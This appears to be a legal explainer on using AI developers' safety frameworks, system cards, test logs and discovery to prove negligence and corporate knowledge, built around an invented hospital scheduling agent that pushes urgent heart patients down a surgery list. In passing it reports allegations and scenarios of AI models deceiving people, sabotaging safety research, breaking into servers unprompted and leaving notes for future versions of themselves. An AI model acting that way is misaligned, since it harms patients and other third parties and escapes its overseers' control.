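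Alongside its own plans, Anthropic lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", and writes that it can't commit to doing all of this alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be good policy reasoning, but it is a weaker answer to someone injured by Anthropic's own model, because a court can find a whole industry's practice careless, as in *The T.J. Hooper*. Anthropic would do better to argue that a particular measure works only if every developer adopts it, and so would not have prevented the injury if Anthropic alone had adopted it.

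The policy also requires Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each risk report and any resulting plans to deploy a model. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report too.

A stated goal does not prove that a safeguard already existed. In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match all its bug-bounty participants combined, and expressed "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished on 6 October. Someone injured in November can therefore ask whether Anthropic used the finished method, but Anthropic can't be faulted for not using it before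 an injury in March.

Delaying a release is also a precaution. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The pause will make it harder for other developers to claim that waiting is never realistic, but it doesn't prove that waiting would have been reasonable for any earlier release, by Anthropic or anyone else.

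In version 3.0 of its framework, which METR compared with its rivals' frameworks in December 2025, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing "the main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. That analysis is also worth requesting, because it may describe how the plaintiff's injury could happen in much more detail than the published categories do.

### When a company breaks its own rule

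In most American courts, a company's breach of its own safety policy is evidence of negligence but not conclusive proof. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys 107 reported cases about internal and other standards. In *Saunders v. Consumers Energy* (2022), for example, a federal court in Michigan treated a power company's internal standards as relevant to whether it had taken due care, but not decisive.

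*Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006) shows how damaging such evidence can be. The company's safety policy required its trucks to have alarms that sound when they reverse. A driver reversed a truck that had no alarm and killed a police officer. The case was criminal, but the prosecution had to prove negligence, and the highest court in Massachusetts treated the breach of policy as evidence of negligence.

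Courts admit a company's internal rules as evidence because they show what dangers the company had noticed and what precautions it thought practical. Breaking those rules doesn't conclusively prove negligence, because the law sets the standard of care and a company's rules may require more than the law does. If every breach were automatically negligent, a company with ambitious rules would be worse off than one with none.

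For that last reason, some courts have kept the rules from the jury altogether. In *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway* (1898), Minnesota's highest court held that a company can't fix its legal duty to others by adopting private rules. It added that using the rules against companies would encourage them to have none. Virginia's highest court took the same position in 1915 and reaffirmed it in 1983. New York's highest court took a narrower position in *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), saying that breach of an internal rule isn't evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care.

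Ruth Ann Wright sued Wal-Mart after slipping on a puddle in one of its garden departments. The trial judge told jurors that the store's manuals tended to show what Wal-Mart itself recognised as ordinary care. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the test for ordinary care is what a reasonable store would do, not what Wal-Mart believed.

An AI developer in New York would probably argue that its framework demands more than reasonable care. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by one of the people who developed the idea of such policies with METR, gives this argument some support. It says one original goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on reducing risks. But OpenAI wrote that its Frontier Governance Framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", so it would struggle to argue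 that the same document goes far beyond ordinary care. Even where a court won't accept a framework as proof of the standard of care, a plaintiff can still offer it to prove what the developer knew.

The breach must also have contributed to the injury. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had fallen short of its policy in several ways. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is very unlikely to have injured anyone. Omitting the techniques could matter more, because a test without them may understate what a model can do.

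Plaintiffs sometimes go further and argue that a company created a legal duty by adopting a policy. A federal court in Kansas rejected this argument in 2017, when farmers and others sued the seed company Syngenta over financial losses from its genetically modified corn. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts typically require proof that someone relied on the undertaking or that it increased the risk. Few people read a safety framework before using a chatbot, but a hospital that chose a model because of its developer's published safeguards might be able to prove reliance.

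SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to violate its own framework, which could help a plaintiff prove negligence. California law presumes negligence when a defendant violates a statute and so causes the kind of injury the statute was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. A plaintiff could argue that violating the framework triggers this presumption. The developer would reply that it wrote the rule itself, and that SB 53 was designed to prevent only catastrophes.

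### What a standard proves about earlier knowledge

Published industry standards are often the easiest way to show what a field knew, but a standard may have been published too late to prove what the field knew at the relevant time. In *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 could not, by itself, prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

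A later standard can still prove that a precaution was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court allowed plaintiffs to use a standard published after the defendant made its lift, because they offered it to show that a more stable design had been possible, not that the manufacturer should have known about the standard.

The same distinction would apply to the agent that moved a heart patient down the surgery list in July. Suppose an engineering body publishes a standard in August that requires a nurse to approve such changes. The standard supports the claim that nurse approval was already possible when the developer released the agent in June, since the method needs no new technology, but it doesn't prove what the developer knew at the time. To prove knowledge, the family could look for earlier drafts of the standard and check whether any of the developer's engineers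 sat on the committee.

Courts also consider who wrote a standard and how. Hurwitz and Lu describe one court that trusted a standard because of the international process behind it, and another that noted doubts about whether a committee represented a broad section of the industry. They class system cards and red-team reports as "quasi-standards", and expect courts to be more comfortable with mature engineering documents than with these. Compliance with a standard can also help a developer defend against punitive damages, because courts have treated it as evidence against conscious disregard of a risk.

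The survey is a guide to the cases but doesn't replace reading them. Its sample is not comprehensive, and Hurwitz and Lu explain that ChatGPT helped find the patterns and wrote the first draft of the case analysis, which they then revised.

### Whether shared promises amount to a custom

Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared, eleven describe how the company would protect model weights from theft and nine give conditions for halting deployment, but only seven commit to tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities.

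A custom need not be universal. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was severely cut when an ordinary glass shower door broke, and New York's highest court let the jury consider evidence that landlords commonly used shatterproof glass. The practice only had to be well defined in the same business, so that a landlord either knew about it or was careless not to know.

By that test, checking whether a new model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks looks close to a custom among the largest developers. Halting deployment does not, because a custom consists of what companies do, and a conditional promise to stop shows only what they say they would do. A plaintiff should therefore pair the frameworks with system cards, which show whether the companies ran the tests they promised.

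Similar wording in safety frameworks can make developers seem to agree more than they do. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a free template based mainly on the EU code, and METR warns that it doesn't consider the template state of the art. If ten companies copy a clause from it, that may show only that they used the same template. A company's own description of a practice as standard is better evidence of agreement. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and a developer that lists a practice under that heading can't easily deny later that it was common.

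Industry customs can also weaken. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment of the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to reduce their own commitments. If they do, a developer may be able to show that its weaker safeguards were normal for the industry.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in early February 2026. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

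OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require those safeguards only when high cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It said it had explained this in the model's system card. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

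The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and the allegation remains untested.

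Suppose GPT-5.3-Codex had broken into another company's servers in March, unprompted, while doing a routine job. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's own documents would supply most of the victim's case by showing that OpenAI knew the model had reached the threshold, had written that such a model needed certain safeguards, and released it without them. A court would still treat OpenAI's violation of its own rule as evidence of negligence, not as proof.

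OpenAI broke no rule on its own reading, but its defence would depend on whether it reasonably believed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Proxy tests and a panel of experts are a respectable basis for that belief. However, OpenAI knew that the tests weren't definitive, and it has treated models as crossing other thresholds when it couldn't rule out that they had. The victim would ask why OpenAI wasn't as cautious about autonomy.

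Under OpenAI's reading, a model that combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy needs extra safeguards. This also creates a problem for OpenAI with later models, because METR's rough time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later would make it harder for OpenAI to say that Sol lacked autonomy.

The victim's lawyer should find out when OpenAI adopted its reading of the framework. If notes from 2025 already mention the autonomy condition, most of the Midas Project's argument fails. If the condition first appears after GPT-5.3-Codex reached the threshold, it will look like an excuse. If a criminal had directed the attack, the dispute would hardly matter, because safeguards against a model that misbehaves on its own might not stop one following a criminal's orders.

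### Weakened and rewritten frameworks

A company that drops a safeguard still knows about the risk that led to it. OpenAI's handling of persuasion is an example. In December 2023, the company published the first version of its framework, which covered the risk that models would become dangerously persuasive (OpenAI, 2023). At the most serious level, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

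OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune (*OpenAI updated its safety framework*, 2025) that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and monitor use for violations. In May 2026, OpenAI included "harmful manipulation" as a category in its Frontier Governance Framework, though it calls its approach exploratory. Someone harmed by an AI-run influence campaign in late 2025, when neither framework covered the risk, could still use the 2023 version of the Preparedness Framework as evidence that OpenAI knew of the risk.

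OpenAI's best answer would be that it had replaced one precaution with another. It said it made the change because persuasion risks didn't fit the framework's criteria for severe harm, which doesn't establish that the danger had gone away. thezvi rejects this reasoning in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for a wider response from society doesn't relieve OpenAI of its responsibility to do its part. A revision would help a developer more if tests had shown that the old safeguard didn't work or that the danger wasn't real.

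The same 2025 revision loosened OpenAI's earlier commitment not to release a model above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it could release a "high" risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. If OpenAI ever used that exception, it could not say that it had failed to recognise the danger, and would have to persuade a jury that its own release added little to the risk.

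Anthropic's change was more fundamental. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the next capability threshold or had the required safeguards. The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the commitment to reduce risks to acceptable levels regardless of what competitors did. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research.

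That sequence doesn't prove that Anthropic relaxed the policy because its models were about to trigger it, and the reason Anthropic stated publicly was competition. A plaintiff's lawyer would still ask for the drafts and the messages about them. Anthropic could cite GovAI's view that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. Anthropic would be in a worse position if it had left the old promise on its website and quietly ignored it.

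A developer may change the definitions in its safety framework as well as the promises. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists that change and an updated threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic reported in April that one model was below a threshold and in August that a stronger model was also below it, a lawyer should compare the definitions before concluding that the second model was as safe as the first.

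## Establishing when the company knew, and through whom

The date on a system card won't show when the hospital agent's developer first knew about the scheduling fault. Companies often publish findings weeks or months after making them, and people inside a company hear about a finding at different times.

### The dates of a single finding

| Date | What it can prove | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
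| The test ran | The result existed and staff could have read it | Test logs |
| Someone noticed the result | At least one person knew | Chat messages, bug reports |
| A manager received a report | Someone with the power to act knew | Emails, meeting papers |
| The company decided to release the model | The people who approved it had the finding, or went ahead without it | Approval records |
| The company published the finding | The company knew by this date at the latest | System card |
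| The company revised what it had published | It had learned more or found a mistake | Saved copies, revision history |

The company must have known of a finding by the date it was published, and may have known earlier. OpenAI, for example, noticed irregular activity in May 2026, about two months before the public heard of the Hugging Face intrusion. A lawyer should work backwards from publication, through drafts of the system card and reviewers' comments, to the first message about the result and the log of the test.

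The date on a log or file can be misleading. Many computer systems record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a test logged as finishing at 1 a.m. UTC on 1 June finished on the evening of 31 May in San Francisco. Copying a file can also give it a new date.

How early a developer must have known about a problem depends on what it could still do about it. Before release, it can delay the launch, so a finding that reaches the decision-makers the day before is early enough. Once hospitals are using the agent, the developer may need time to build a fix, and the English courts allowed the knitting companies such time in *Baker*. But the developer can often warn its customers the same day.

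### Matching the tested version to the released one

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT under their existing names. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI distinguishes the versions by month in its August system card, but two people who used "GPT-5.6 Sol" on the same afternoon may have used different models. A lawyer therefore needs to know which product the injured person used and when, and should ask for the exact version recorded in the developer's logs.

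The model version can matter a great deal. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm, the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.852 and the June version scored 0.967, so the share of messages that broke OpenAI's policy fell from about 15% to about 3%. A lawyer for someone harmed before the June update needs the May figure. The August system card doesn't show when OpenAI first obtained that figure, so the lawyer would have to ask for the original test.

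The August version of Sol scored 0.901 on the same test. OpenAI acknowledged that this was a statistically significant decline from the June model, but said it had seen no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model online. OpenAI therefore knew of the lower score by 6 August. It warns against comparing scores from different cards because its tests and graders change, so the difference between 0.901 and the 0.856 in July's card does not show that Sol had improved.

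Even when the name and month match, the developer may have tested a slightly different model from the one it released. OpenAI ran its August cybersecurity tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints", which are saved versions from late in training. It said that it added no training designed to improve hacking skills after that. This is a good reason to apply the results to the released model in a case about hacking, but a weaker one if the case concerns some other behaviour that later training changed. The test settings can also differ from those in the released product. OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT.

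A finding about an earlier model can give the developer notice about its successor. OpenAI didn't rerun its tests of whether Sol could speed up AI research on the August version, because that version's general capabilities were similar to those of the July version. A developer that relies on an old model's good results will struggle to argue that the same model's bad results were irrelevant. It can still respond by showing what it changed and how it checked the change. The notice is strongest for a minor update and weaker for a model that the developer trained from scratch.

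When saving a version of an online card, a lawyer should keep the whole page and any linked documents, and record the time and web address. Hashing each file produces a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, which makes tampering easy to detect. Public web archives may have older copies, but their dates show when the page was copied, not when the company edited it. If a copy from 3 March lacks a warning and a copy from 20 March contains it, the company added the warning between those dates. The company's revision history should give the exact day.

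### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

A company can know things only through people, and imputation is the legal rule that treats their knowledge as the company's. The rule comes from the law of agency, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal and under the principal's control. Employees are agents of their company.

Under section 5.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal has notice of a fact that its agent "knows or has reason to know", if the fact is material to the agent's duties. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers opened packs of shingles with the manufacturer's terms printed on the wrapping. The homeowners who hired them couldn't plead ignorance of the terms, because the roofers had notice of them. By the same rule, an employee who tests the hospital agent for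 scheduling faults gives the company knowledge of any fault the employee sees, but a recruiter who overhears two engineers discussing the fault probably doesn't, because it isn't material to the recruiter's duties.

Imputation doesn't depend on the tester telling anyone. DeMott (2003), in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?*, explains that it applies even if the agent hid the fact from the principal or the principal had asked not to hear it. Otherwise the people in charge could keep bad news with employees who never deal with customers. DeMott, who led the drafting of this Restatement, accepts that the rule can seem unfair to a principal that supervised its agents carefully.

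"Reason to know" covers what an agent could reasonably infer from facts the agent already has. In DeMott's example, an estate agent sees small piles of sawdust around a building's foundations and looks no further. The estate agent has reason to know about termites, and so does the seller. If the estate agent never inspected the building, there is no knowledge to impute to the seller, and the buyer has to argue that someone had a duty to inspect it. Likewise, a tester who sees two urgent patients drop down the list has reason to know that something is wrong, but a tester who skipped the test does not.

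The rule has exceptions. A company isn't charged with what its agent has forgotten, though some courts presume that people remember what they learned recently. It also isn't usually charged with the knowledge of an agent who was working against it, such as an engineer whom a rival had bribed to hide the fault. That exception would not cover an engineer who kept quiet for fear of delaying the launch and losing a bonus. DeMott treats such silence as a predictable result of the incentives the principal created.

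AI researchers often move between companies and take their knowledge with them. Most American courts don't ask where an agent learned a fact, so a company can be held to know what its engineer read in a paper at home. But courts don't impute facts that the agent must keep confidential for someone else, so a new employer normally wouldn't be held to know what a researcher remembers of a competitor's secret tests. English law has been narrower, and in 1884 a court refused to impute to a company what its secretary had learned at a relative's funeral about a claim on the company's shares. DeMott doubts that a modern court would go so far in every kind of case.

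### Adding employees' knowledge together

Imputation is harder to apply when several employees each knew something but none knew enough to see the danger. The best-known case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000 from one branch, each time handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but didn't report these.

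The trial judge told jurors that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew at work, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The bank objected that jurors could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeal court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

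The prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully, which it did without adding together what different employees knew. A teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to report McDonough, "a good customer". The court also thought jurors could find the bank flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

Jurors could consider the bank's later conduct as evidence of its earlier attitude. Investigators told the bank in August 1984 that the withdrawals were reportable, but it filed no reports until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. Later conduct can also help date an AI developer's knowledge. If a developer releases a fix an hour after the first customer complaint, a lawyer should ask when it started work on the fix.

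Other courts have refused to add up separate pieces of knowledge to prove fraud. *United States v. Science Applications* (D.C. Circuit, 2010) concerned a company that had advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material. The government alleged that the company had hidden its business ties to firms with an interest in that work, and won about $6.5 million under the False Claims Act, which covers knowingly or recklessly false claims for payment. The D.C. Circuit set that award aside because the trial judge had told jurors to pool the employees' knowledge. Jurors might have found that the company "knew" its claims were false although no single person knew about both the contract and the conflicting work.

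The D.C. Circuit said that *Bank of New England* was different because specific employees there had the wrongful intent. It added that the False Claims Act already deals with companies that organise themselves to avoid the truth, because the Act covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard.

In a later case about surgical gowns, the court similarly held that three employees' alleged knowledge of problems with the gowns didn't show that the corporation intended to defraud anyone, according to AICD's *US class action over PPE use highlights issues of corporate accountability*. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that a senior Justice Department official doesn't want companies held criminally liable for knowledge scattered among their staff. That prosecution policy doesn't bind a court hearing an injury claim.

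### Why negligence needs less

The D.C. Circuit objected that pooling employees' knowledge punished "negligence or mistake by another name". That objection has less force in a negligence case, where negligence is what the plaintiff is trying to prove. The same court accepted that employees' negligent acts can count as the company's, even though those acts cannot add up to an intent to deceive.

A tester who sees the hospital agent push heart patients down the list and doesn't report it may have been careless. The employer is normally liable for an employee's carelessness at work, whatever its managers knew. The company may also have been careless itself if it gave testers no quick way to report problems. Either way, the family has to prove that a report would have prevented the death. If the managers would reasonably have released the agent anyway, the tester's silence didn't cause the death.

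Knowledge of a defect can be divided within a company, as it was at General Motors. Jennings (2016) cites at least 100 deaths attributed to the company's faulty ignition switches, and clear evidence that it was aware of the defects. Some of its engineers knew that the switch could turn off a moving car, but they treated this as an inconvenience and didn't realise that it also disabled the airbags. A plaintiff doesn't need a theory of collective knowledge if they can show that a reasonable company would have connected those facts.

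English courts can also attribute to a company what employees well below board level knew. After a fire at its factory, the manufacturer Howmet unsuccessfully sued the maker of a thermolevel, a device meant to prevent fires in heated tanks. Gowling WLG's *Ignorance of senior managers is not always bliss* explains that three managers and three operators knew the device was malfunctioning. The Court of Appeal attributed their knowledge to Howmet because its directors had entrusted them with running the equipment safely. The magazine Building reports that after an earlier fire Howmet had relied on its operators' vigilance instead of the device.

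The court called this collective knowledge, but the six employees knew about the same fault, so the court didn't have to combine pieces of information held by different people. The case also shows that imputation can hurt the plaintiff. If the hospital sued the agent's developer, the developer could point to nurses who had known for weeks that the agent was misranking patients.

### Outside testers

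Contractors who follow the developer's test plan and take instructions from its staff look like the developer's agents, so what they notice may count as the developer's knowledge even before they report it. An independent evaluator that chooses its own methods and reaches its own conclusions probably isn't under the developer's control. If it isn't, the developer knows only what the evaluator tells it. Some testers work for competing developers. If a tester must keep one client's results confidential, courts shouldn't treat another client as knowing them.

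The contract between the developer and the tester will help a court decide how much control the developer had, and it may name the person who receives urgent findings. DeMott distinguishes knowledge from notification, which is a message meant to affect the parties' legal rights and duties. A notification normally takes effect when it reaches an agent with authority to receive it, even if the agent never passes it on. If the contract requires testers to notify the developer's safety manager of serious faults, the relevant date is when the manager receives the notice, even if the manager opens it or tells the board later.

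### Warnings that nobody read

If an automated test records a failure in a log that nobody opens, there is no human knowledge to impute, and Kleinberger (2011) writes in an agency law textbook that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent. An unread log therefore doesn't prove actual knowledge and can't trigger the superior-knowledge rule. It can be strong evidence of constructive knowledge, because a reasonable developer that runs a safety test will look at the result. If an engineer saw a red warning and chose not to click on it, the engineer had reason to know of the failure, and section 5.03 applies.

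Developers may reply that their logs contain millions of lines. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes that a company's knowledge should depend on how quickly and reliably it could have found a fact. A simplified version of Perrier's score is

score = (1 − e) ÷ (1 + t/T)

where e is the search's error rate, t is the time it takes and T is a reference time suited to the situation. The company counts as knowing the fact if the score passes a threshold that depends on the stakes. With a reference time of one hour, a six-minute search that is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.86. A 200-hour search with the same error rate scores 0.005.

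Perrier is right that ignorance of an easily searched record is a poor excuse. But a search often looks easy only after the accident, when everyone knows what to look for, so the score could reintroduce hindsight bias. A court should also ask whether anything would have prompted the developer to search in May. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) suggests a useful comparison with how similar companies would have handled the same information. If they would have sent any failure involving an urgent patient to a human reviewer, the size of the log doesn't excuse the developer's ignorance.

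A model's own written reasoning raises the same problem. Before it acts, the hospital agent might write that delaying a certain patient could be fatal. This doesn't give the developer actual knowledge, because the model isn't legally the developer's agent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes using the way an AI system operates as evidence of fault by the people behind it, without treating the system as a legal person. Under that approach, the written reasoning could help show that the developer should have built in a check.

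The developer learns of a model's reasoning when an employee reads it. Even then, the developer may have notice only that something is wrong, since Perrier points out that it is often unclear whether such reasoning contributes to the model's decisions.

A company might also use a model to read incoming safety reports. If a hospital sends a complaint to the company's reporting address and the model wrongly closes it as a duplicate, no employee will see it. A court would probably still find that the company had notice, because it invited complaints at that address and chose to let software handle them.

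### Dating the company's knowledge in an invented case

In this version of the hospital case, the developer releases the agent on 15 June and the patient dies on 10 July.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 May | An automated test records that the agent moved an urgent heart patient down the list. Nobody opens the log. |
| 12 May | One engineer learns that the agent favours short operations when theatres are full. Another learns that hospitals book urgent heart operations as long ones. They never compare notes. |
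| 20 May | A contractor sees the agent push heart patients down the list and tells nobody at the company. |
| 28 May | The contractor's report reaches the developer's safety manager, who reads it. |
| 20 August | The developer describes the fault in an updated system card. |

| Rule | When the company knew | What the family must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Publication alone | By 20 August | Nothing more, but the date is too late to help |
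| Imputation from the manager | 28 May | The fault was material to the manager's job |
| Imputation from the contractor | 20 May | The contractor was the developer's agent |
| Collective knowledge | 12 May | The court will combine what the two engineers knew |
| Constructive knowledge | Soon after 4 May | A reasonable developer would have read the log |

The family should rely mainly on 28 May. The court would then not have to combine what different people knew or decide whether the contractor was an agent, and the developer still had 18 days to postpone the release.

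The earlier dates could matter more in a fraud claim. If the developer had assured the hospital on 25 May that it knew of no scheduling faults, what the two engineers separately knew probably wouldn't prove that it meant to deceive. The contractor's knowledge might not prove this either, unless the contractor knew about the assurance. An assurance on 5 June would be much more dangerous for the developer if the safety manager had approved it.

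If the developer had instead released the agent on 25 May and the patient had died two days later, the manager's knowledge would have come too late to support the negligence claim. The unread log might then be the family's best evidence, because they would only have to show that a reasonable developer would have opened it within three weeks.

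## Obtaining unpublished findings and getting them admitted

The unread log and the contractor's report are on the developer's servers. Before the heart patient's family can use them in court, the family's lawyer has to stop the developer from deleting them, get copies, and persuade a judge to let the jury see them.

### Preservation letters and regulators' subpoenas

Discovery may not begin until months after an injury, and many companies automatically delete chat messages and logs long before then. The lawyer should therefore start with a preservation letter, which asks the developer to keep relevant evidence. American courts expect a company to keep such evidence once it should reasonably foresee a lawsuit, even without a letter, but a letter makes it hard for the developer to claim that it didn't foresee one.

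On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter about the Hugging Face intrusion that is a good model for specifying which records to seek. Several of its eleven categories would suit almost any case about a developer's knowledge, including how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, similar earlier incidents, staff complaints about safeguards, and anyone who knew about these things. One category quotes a press report that an agent had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself, and covers whatever OpenAI did in response. The attorneys general say that such incidents put OpenAI on notice, but no court has tested that claim. Quoting the report makes it hard for OpenAI to claim that it didn't know which records they meant.

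The family's lawyer should also cover automatic deletion, drafts and outside testers, which the letter from the attorneys general doesn't mention. The lawyer should also ask the developer to keep the exact version of the agent the hospital used, with its settings, instructions and tools, because otherwise nobody can rerun the test.

A state attorney general can demand documents before anyone sues. On 20 August Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer-protection law, making sixteen requests. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation* (2026) treats every version of a document that differs in any way as a separate document, so OpenAI must also produce drafts and annotated copies. If a document no longer exists, OpenAI must explain who destroyed it, when, how and why. If OpenAI withholds a document as privileged, it must give the document's date,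 author, recipients and subject. A private lawyer can use most of these instructions in an ordinary discovery request.

The family can't issue a subpoena of this kind, but it can ask the developer for copies of whatever it gave to regulators. There may be several sets of these documents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that a coalition of states was already seeking information from OpenAI in June, before the intrusion. Judges don't always order a company to hand over a complete set, since an investigation may cover far more than the lawsuit does.

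### Discovery requests and depositions

Once the lawsuit is under way, federal rules let each side obtain any unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the needs of the case. State rules are broadly similar. The family should ask for these records.

| Record | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Evaluation logs | The result, the date, the version and settings tested, and who opened the log |
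| Draft system cards | Findings or warnings that someone cut, and the comments explaining why |
| Minutes of release meetings | Who approved the release, what they had read, and who objected |
| Risk registers (lists of known risks and who is responsible for each) | When the risk first appeared, how serious the developer thought it was, and what the person responsible did |
| Incident tickets | Complaints from customers and staff, and any that the developer closed without a fix |
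| Outside testers' contracts and reports | When each finding reached the company, and what the testers had agreed not to examine |

The developer is likely to object that a request for "all documents about safety" is disproportionate. A request for every test between February and 10 July in which the agent changed an urgent patient's place will be much harder to resist. The lawyer can send a separate subpoena to the contractor, whose copy of the report may carry a different date from the developer's.

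Documents seldom show who read them, so the lawyer will also need depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. A party in federal court normally gets ten, each lasting up to seven hours. It makes sense to question the testers and the safety manager before the executives, because judges often won't let a party question senior executives until it has questioned people with more direct knowledge of the facts.

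The lawyer can also make the company itself testify under Federal Rule 30(b)(6). The company chooses a witness and has to prepare that person with the information reasonably available to it. This is a good way to collect facts scattered among employees, such as what each of the two engineers knew but never told the other. But if the witness puts the two facts together for a deposition next year, that doesn't prove anyone had done so in May.

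English litigation uses depositions much less, but an English court can order disclosure before a claim begins if the applicant and the respondent are both likely to be parties to it.

### Whistleblowers and confidential filings

Employees can tell a lawyer or regulator which records exist. California's SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act. They must make the report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. The documents shared each quarter could show when a company's board learned of a danger.

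SB 53 probably wouldn't protect a tester worried about heart patients dying one at a time, who would have to rely on general whistleblower laws. Federal trade-secret law also gives a person immunity for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity doesn't make it safe to copy everything on a company laptop. The family's lawyer can usually speak to former employees without the developer's permission, but must avoid discussing what they told the developer's lawyers.

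The fifteen attorneys general demanded that OpenAI not punish protected whistleblowers. Alabama then asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that this request has no date limit. The list would help investigators find witnesses, but people who had complained in confidence might regret having done so. The family could limit its own request to concerns about scheduling.

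A court can also require the developer to produce its copies of confidential filings, such as its SB 53 summaries on internal models, but the family may find nothing in them about the order of patients on a surgery list.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the European Union

Courts in much of Europe have traditionally given claimants far less access to an opponent's documents. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) changes this for claims about defective products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Under article 9, an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible may ask a court to order disclosure. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets.

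The judge can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), this may mean compiling or classifying the evidence instead of just handing over existing documents. That could be very useful to a family facing millions of lines of test logs.

Under article 10, the court presumes that the product was defective if the developer fails to disclose required evidence. It also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

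If technical complexity still makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, the court must also presume whichever the claimant has shown to be likely. The developer can rebut all these presumptions.

The presumptions concern the product, not what the developer knew, because this form of liability doesn't depend on knowledge. Disclosed test results still matter if the developer argues that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland has long excluded that argument, known as the development-risk defence.

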